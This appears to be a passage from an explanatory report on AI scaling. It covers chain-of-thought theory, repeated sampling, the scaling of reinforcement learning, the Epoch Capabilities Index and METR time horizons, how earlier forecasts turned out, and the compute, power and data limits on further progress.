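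### Does scale reorganise reasoning?

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) looks inside models for the kind of change that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. It compares Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on law, science, mathematics and code, using over 25,000 chains of thought. At each token, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Anderson measured how many independent directions it takes to capture 95% of the variation in these lists across many questions. A lower number means the model represents the questions more compactly.

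| Subject | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |
| Code | 115 | 92 |

In law, the larger model's representations also moved in a more similar direction from the start of an answer to the end. In code, they formed clearer clusters. Anderson concludes that scale restructures reasoning in some subjects but not in others, and compares the change in law to crystallisation.

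There is too little evidence for that conclusion. Two sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one, as Anderson acknowledges. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size isn't the only difference. The numbers in the table describe the last token of the question, before the model has written any reasoning. The legal task was to sort Supreme Court opinions into 14 subject areas, so the drop from 501 to 274 could mean that the larger model recognises the subject more clearly as it reads.

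Some of the measurements also look odd. Three of the eight results are exactly 501, and the same three all score 9.82 on a second measure of complexity, which may mean that the method hit a ceiling. If so, the study could have missed a change in mathematics. The low numbers for code partly reflect the size of the test, because 164 programming problems can't vary in more than 163 directions.

The study also doesn't report whether the larger model gave better legal answers, or whether the compact structure helped. Larger models usually do better at mathematics, where Anderson found no reorganisation, so reasoning can apparently improve a great deal without it.

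Even if later work confirms the result, it wouldn't be a difference in kind, since more parameters would have produced it. It could still be a real change in how a model reasons. To show that, researchers would have to alter the compact structure inside the larger model and check whether its legal reasoning changed. Anderson leaves that experiment for future work.

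## What do reinforcement learning and longer thinking add?

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model perform more sequential steps than its layers allow, and reinforcement learning trains it to use those steps well. Together they probably explain most of the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same pretraining loss. The gains follow fairly regular curves, but each further gain takes more compute than the last. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning or makes existing reasoning more reliable.

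### Why a fixed network needs written steps

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can compute per token. Wider layers let it do more work in parallel but don't raise that limit.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit with a problem that amounts to tracking a twenty-sided die, which has 60 possible orientations, through a series of turns. The order of the turns matters, so counting them doesn't help. Small networks that had to answer immediately could follow about 8 turns with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Four-layer networks that learned to write down the orientation after every turn were right at every length up to 128 turns. When the team replaced those notes with filler, which gives a network more text to process but no intermediate results to build on, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

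*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much the written steps add in theory. Its results cover finite-state machines, which switch between a fixed set of states as they read an input, much as the die changes orientation with each turn.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Cannot simulate every finite-state machine |
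| About log n | Little more, if anything |
| About n | Can simulate any finite-state machine |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve within a fixed power of n steps |

The limits in the table rest on standard but unproved conjectures about computation, and they apply to inputs of unlimited length. A fixed network can do better on shorter inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The network combines neighbouring turns into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so ten rounds cover 1,024 turns. With the paper's construction, 32 layers are enough for inputs of 107 symbols, and 80 layers for 440,000. Widening the layers instead works much less well, because the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power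 of the input's length.

Trained models fall far short of this. He and colleagues gave the same problem, described in words, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. These models have many more layers than the small networks, but without a chain of thought, none scored above 3%, even with only four turns. A network may have enough layers to do a calculation without having learned to do it in training.

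Thinking time can therefore make up for size when a model needs more steps, but not when it lacks a fact that it can't deduce. It also adds little on tasks that a model can handle in parallel in one pass, such as sorting messages into categories. Some mathematics problems seem to need a chain, while others don't. When He and colleagues replaced the chains of four reasoning models with filler, scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 points. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, with the largest model solving the most. Extra size let a model do more in one pass but didn't shrink the share of problems that needed a chain. These models had learned to answer after a chain, though, so the test may underestimate what a model trained to answer immediately could do.

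### Longer answers and repeated attempts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, contains the best-known early evidence that longer thinking improves a model's performance. On the AIME mathematics competition, o1's accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, both for compute spent on reinforcement learning and for compute spent on thinking. This means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. For example, if ten times the thinking adds 15 points, the next 15 points take ten times as much again. The trend must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%.

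Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive a line like this by treating reasoning as a partly random search through the skills that a network has learned. The same pattern is easier to explain for repeated sampling, in which a model attempts a problem many times independently. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

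1 − (1 − p)^k

For a problem that a model solves on 2% of attempts, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Correct answers on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 35 | 51% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 87% | 2 |
| 250 | 99.4% | 5 |

With 100 attempts the model will probably find a correct answer, but about 98 of its answers will be wrong, so picking one at random still works only 2% of the time. Taking the most common answer also fails if the model makes the same mistake on, say, 10% of attempts. To benefit from the extra attempts, the user needs a way to check answers, such as running a program's tests or using a proof checker.

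*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference this makes on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults that come with tests. An open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the faults in one attempt and 56% when given 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. If the model's chance had been 15.9% on every fault, it would have fixed practically all of them in 250 attempts, so its chance on the remaining faults must have been far lower. This spread can produce the straight line, because when success rates are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly the same number of new problems.

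Extra attempts helped much less when the team had no automatic way to check answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters found at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when voting or a learned scoring model chose the final answer, the same increase in attempts raised the share of correct answers from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. These methods work better when a model is usually right. OpenAI reports that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems in one attempt, 83% by voting among 64 answers and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers.

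Repeated attempts can also make up for a model's smaller size, up to a point. Brown and colleagues found that, with equal compute, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved more problems than the 70-billion version on three mathematics tests. On competitive programming, the larger model almost always used compute better. The small Pythia models solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because their training text had too little code.

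### Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

Scores in reinforcement learning can't follow a power law forever either, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = S + (A − S) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C. S is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. It reaches 40% when C equals M, 56% at ten times M, and 59.6% at a hundred times M.

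In their largest run, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip). The curve they fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 2 points of each other. This is impressive for a notoriously noisy process, but the forecast was much easier than Chinchilla's because it only covered a doubling of the same model's training. The model was also scored on problems held back from the training collection, so the kinds of questions were familiar.

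The team also used shorter runs to choose between methods, since some that led early on had lower ceilings. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. So the ceiling in the equation applies to one model and one recipe, and a better recipe or a larger model can raise it.

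Estimating the ceiling is hard until the curve starts to bend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to two training runs, then extended each run to nearly twice the compute. Both shapes fitted the early data almost equally well. Afterwards one run stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics, the main training subject, and less so for code and planning.

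### New reasoning or more reliable reasoning?

A model's score can rise because it solves problems it never could before, or because it succeeds more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. With a single attempt, models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

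A model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems from a set of school mathematics problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with correct reasoning. They conclude that current reinforcement learning helps a model find reasoning it already has, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation from a stronger model did add new patterns of reasoning.

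Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 2%, for an average of 26%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 45%. But given 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

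The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training was too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for 16,000 GPU-hours. The project reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might lead to new reasoning.

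Cheng and colleagues found both effects with a single training method. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen3-14B usually solved fewer mathematics problems in 1,024 attempts than its base model. But on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. In 16 answers per question, the trained model used fewer strategies on average than the base model (2.7 against 3.2), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that never appeared in the base model's 16.

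The base model may already have had those strategies. If it uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 sampled answers will use it. Cheng and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves just by changing how often it picks strategies it already has. This is a possible explanation, but the proof doesn't rule out other changes in real models.

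Much of the dispute depends on what counts as being able to solve a problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough attempts. They used at most a couple of thousand attempts, which is a sensible limit for competition problems but a poor one for long tasks. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 99% per step and the steps are independent. On a 200-step task, the trained model succeeds about 13% of the time, while the base model would need around 24 quintillion attempts on average to succeed once. Training that only makes a model more reliable at steps it could already do can therefore let it complete long tasks that were practically impossible for it before.

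Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. Frontier developers may therefore not need reinforcement learning to create anything fundamentally new.

### How much does each gain cost?

The compute used for reinforcement learning grew quickly because it started from very little. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this growth can't last. Ord estimates that developers must increase reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold to get the same gain as from 100 times as much thinking.

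The estimate comes from OpenAI's charts of AIME scores. *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates from the o1 chart that scores rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the training compute, which implies that going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times as much. A later chart that includes o3 shows scores rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold. That is about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training, compared with 30 for each tenfold increase in thinking.

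Ord thinks most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer chains of thought. If so, the benefit requires more compute both in training and every time someone uses the model. Ord acknowledges some evidence against this view, which is that reasoning models still beat their base models on mathematics and science with thinking turned off. He accepts that answers of a fixed length improve somewhat, but doesn't think they improve enough to drive AI progress.

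Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of this but doubts that the burden will last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. It also says the data on scaling reinforcement learning is limited. Khatri and colleagues' results support caution about extrapolating from that data, because on an S-curve the gain from a tenfold increase in compute depends on how close the model is to its ceiling, and a change of method can raise the ceiling. Ord's exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 is a fair reading of one company's results on one competition, but it may not hold for other tasks or newer training methods.

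### Where more thinking fails

Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models fail on hard enough problems. They tested models on puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs one disc at a time. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to think less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help much.

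Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the tests caused some of these failures. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out within their output limits, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models could write a program that prints the moves when asked for one. All-or-nothing scoring also lowers scores on long puzzles. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right would almost never solve it. That could explain why scores collapsed, but not why the models began to think less.

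Output limits can't explain every failure on long procedures. In He and colleagues' version of the die problem, Qwen3-32B could finish its chain of thought but scored 62% with four turns, 29% with eight and at most 7.5% with more than eight, even though the prompt gave the result of every possible turn. The models tested were open, and the strongest models of late 2026 may manage much longer sequences.

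Longer thinking can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes simple questions padded with irrelevant details. In one example, the question is how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but the prompt also mentions a probability. Claude models were more likely to be distracted by such details when they thought for longer.

Laber and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy on mathematics and logic fell, or rose and then fell, as chains of thought got longer. Some of this decline may only reflect difficulty, since harder problems lead to both longer chains and more mistakes. But if there is a best length, a developer with extra compute may do better with several shorter chains than with one very long one. Researchers still disagree about which is better. A model continuing a long chain can use its earlier results but may also build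 on an early mistake, and starting again discards both.

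## How far can the trends be extended?

Simple extrapolations of the main capability trends have been reasonably accurate about a year ahead. When they were wrong, AI usually did better than predicted on benchmarks and worse than predicted in everyday work. Longer extrapolations are much less reliable, because small differences in growth rate compound and several kinds of curve fit the same data.

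### What a point on the index means

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on item response theory, which in a simple form gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. The formula doesn't fix the units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

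Equal steps on this scale aren't necessarily equal steps in ability. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0. A model with ability 0 gets the question right 50% of the time, and abilities of 1, 2 and 3 give 73%, 88% and 95%. Each step multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, but the data can't establish that each step is an equal increase in intelligence. If Epoch AI replaced θ with e^θ and rewrote the formula to match, the new formula would predict the same results, but a straight line over time would become an exponential curve. A sudden bend in the line is better evidence than its overall shape, because a smooth change of units doesn't change the ratio between the slopes just before and just after the bend.

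In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

### What a time horizon means

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve of this form:

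P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour. The horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, and the AI itself often takes much less.

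The table compares the two measures, using index scores from Epoch AI and horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 5.3 hours |

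From GPT-4 to GPT-5, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to a gain of about four or five points on the index. If the index rose 14 points a year, the horizon would double every three to four months. But the two measures match only loosely. Opus 4.5 had the same index score as GPT-5 and a 50% longer horizon, though the margins of error for the two horizons overlap widely (2.8 to 12 hours for Opus 4.5).

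The growth rate also depends on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of the same models. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both sets, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

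The measurement is weakest for long tasks. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five, so it estimated the lengths of the other 26. Timing people on much longer tasks is slow, since one attempt at a 1,000-hour task would take a full-time worker about six months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

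### How solid are the horizons?

Two re-analyses from late 2026 support the broad trend but weaken the case for some uses of it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated how difficulty rises with task length from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

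This could have made progress in 2024 look faster than it was, since the best models crossed the easy stretch around then. But it can't explain all of the fast growth, because the horizon also grew more than fivefold between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past that stretch, and the release of Opus 4.5 nine months later. That is a doubling time of under four months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how errors in the human task times would affect the trend. METR had averaged the successful attempts for each task and treated the result as exact. Counting failed attempts as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every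 horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would affect it. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because their times would understate how long those tasks are. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves predicted later scores. The table lists them from the slowest implied growth to the fastest. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are constants.

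| Curve | Formula or description | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, then steady progress at a new rate |
| Line with an optional bend | One change of slope, if the data justify it | Steady progress at a new rate |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
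| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | The rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The increase in score grows by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite on a definite date |

Epoch AI tested the curves on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test. It fitted each curve to results up to a certain date, measured the error in the curve's predictions for later models, then added the next result and repeated. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, including using only record-setting models or all main releases from three leading companies,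 and checked whether dropping any one result changed which curve predicted best.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up since 2023. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. The reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the non-reasoning models. But several accelerating curves forecast individual metrics nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

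WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fit its results best. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest acceleration. The other three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in abilities that are harder to check.

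The test also had the benefit of hindsight, because Epoch AI chose its candidate curves after reasoning models had appeared. Nobody in 2023 could have drawn the second line. Six months is also a short test. Suppose one forecaster expects the index to keep rising by 14 points a year, and another expects that rate to double every year. After six months their forecasts differ by about 1.4 points, less than the margin of error on most models' scores. After two years they differ by about 33 points.

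### One speed-up or several?

The frontier can also accelerate because a different company takes the lead. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist split the index by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's scores. The slope of Anthropic's scores didn't change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's progress seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about two, and then continued in a roughly straight line. nostalgebraist suggests that the later acceleration may simply reflect Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

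METR leans towards another cause, AI help with research. It thinks this help probably drove much of the gain, though it has no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR had unusual access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge between the two explanations. If the cause was a change of method that each company makes once, today's slope is the one to extend, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the slope should keep rising.

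### The bend in OpenAI's loss

The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss also bends, but at a different time. Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to the 13 models whose losses OpenAI published, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69, where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities, would take more than three years at the old rate and under six months at the new one.

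The bend may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated improvements and spare computing power over a few quick training runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

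If gw is right, the steep slope will end when the backlog runs out, and the average over the whole period is a better guide. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in a little over four years, or roughly 0.05 a year. At that rate, the next 0.07 would take more than a year. Anthropic's curve gives gw's explanation some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. A backlog at OpenAI would explain that difference, but not why Anthropic sped up.

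The bend could also come from the measurement, as Toby Ord suspects. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible because OpenAI used so little test text. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of date. That graph would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, but OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures.

Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index changes slope in early 2026, which is odd if loss and ability are linked. Techkoll reports that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, in a research note of 5 December, suggest this is because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as well as in how well they predict the next one. The indices let models write as much as they need, so better use of long answers can raise scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI's progress may have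 come mostly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, with overall ability rising at a fairly steady rate.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If the hypothesis is correct, the smooth line on the index is the sum of two uneven trends. The line will stay straight only if one source of progress keeps speeding up whenever the other slows, and its past shape doesn't guarantee that.

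### What two years of growth would do

Extrapolated horizons depend heavily on the doubling time. The table starts from a horizon of 10 hours and gives the results in 40-hour working weeks.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Two-year figure in working weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 33 hours | 108 hours | 3 |
| 4 months | 80 hours | 640 hours | 16 |
| 3.5 months | 108 hours | 1,160 hours | 29 |
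| 3 months | 160 hours | 2,560 hours | 64 |

A horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 11-fold in two years, while one that doubles every 3.5 months grows 116-fold, because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor. METR's estimates of the doubling time since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024 cover nearly this whole range. An error in the starting horizon matters less. If the estimated horizon is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the largest error ErnestScribbler considers, the date of any milestone moves by about eight months at a 7-month doubling time and about four months at a 3.5-month one.

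The doubling time may not stay constant either. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a common argument that it should shrink. Once a model has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks, it should need few new skills for tasks of several months. If each step of a task fails independently, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can finish, so halving it at regular intervals keeps the doubling time constant. Task length could grow faster if models also caught most of their own mistakes, because most mistakes would no longer end the attempt.

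The argument is plausible for software, where tests reveal mistakes quickly. It is weaker for work such as choosing a research direction, where a mistake may go unnoticed for months. METR's results on judgment suggest that models still struggle with such work.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores for June 2022. They predicted 12.7% on MATH, the set of competition problems, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Steinhardt reported these results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

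Extending the trend lines would have produced similar errors. When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. The trend implied a little under two and a half hours by November. Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours, and even the bottom of its margin of error was above the forecast.

The index shows the same pattern. Epoch AI calculates that the index's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, to 14 points a year, so the earlier rate was probably around 7. Extending the earlier rate from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127 gives about 139 for November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Extending the later rate from Gemini 3 Pro's score gives about 168 for November 2026, compared with Fable 5.2's 174. That last comparison is rough, because Epoch AI refits the scale as it adds results.

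Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The odds of solving a typical problem rose almost 800-fold in 14 months, doubling about every six weeks. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, so it can't measure further improvement.

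In everyday work, by contrast, forecasts have been too high. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, time horizons calculated from models' index scores, a common method, were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Those forecast in the original version of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times longer, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

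Part of this gap comes from the conversion. Fable 5.2 scored 24 points above GPT-5. At four or five points per doubling, that would imply a horizon of more than 100 hours, far longer than most of the tasks METR has timed people on. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences between the two kinds of work. Benchmark tasks usually have complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a company's research tasks depend on unwritten knowledge and on judgment about what counts as finished.

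The same OpenAI data show fast improvement from a low base. The company estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. If success falls with task length as in the example with β = 1, the 50% horizon nearly tripled in seven months, doubling every four to five months. This estimate is rough because staff may have started giving the agents different tasks. The trend still suggests that METR's growth rate may apply to real work better than its horizons do.

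### Chips, power, data and money

The trends also depend on inputs that can't grow exponentially forever. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. It estimated that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, limited most by electricity and then by chip production. That is 2,000 times 10²⁶ FLOP, a level most of 2026's Claude models stayed below. By the Chinchilla equation, a 2,000-fold increase would remove about two-thirds of the remaining avoidable loss, if developers also had enough text.

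Fourfold annual growth in training compute quickly strains power supplies. Even if chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, runs of the same length would need nearly three times as much power each year. A 100-megawatt run would grow to about 19 gigawatts in five years, roughly the output of 19 large nuclear reactors. If the price of a $1 billion training run rises 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about $100 billion after five years and nearly $10 trillion after ten. Investors might pay $100 billion if AI earns enough, but $10 trillion would be a noticeable share of the world economy.

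Text may run short sooner. If training text grows as the square root of compute, a run with 2,000 times the compute needs about 45 times as much text. A developer already using 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen did, would need about 1,600 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that all public human-written text comes to around 300 trillion tokens. Developers can reuse text, add images and video, or have models generate training data, but the fitted equations don't measure how well those substitutes work.

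Better methods can keep capability rising while these inputs grow more slowly. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while growth in its training compute did not speed up. This counts against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, that extra research effort barely helps without faster growth in chips. Compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and many of the best new methods may work only in larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

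## What would make superintelligence different in kind?

Most definitions describe superintelligence as a stronger AGI, so they can't settle whether it would be a different kind of system. Trends in benchmark scores can't settle it either, because scores measure only differences in degree. People who expect a difference in kind also mean several things by it. Some mean a new mechanism, or the ability to solve problems that no amount of human effort could solve, and improving existing abilities might never produce either. Others mean effects that begin once a system passes some threshold, which can happen through improvements in existing abilities alone.

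### What the definitions assume

The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The working definition given earlier is based on Nick Bostrom's in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both definitions are based on what a machine can achieve, so a machine that thought as people do, only faster, could qualify, and so could one with thoughts that nobody has ever had.

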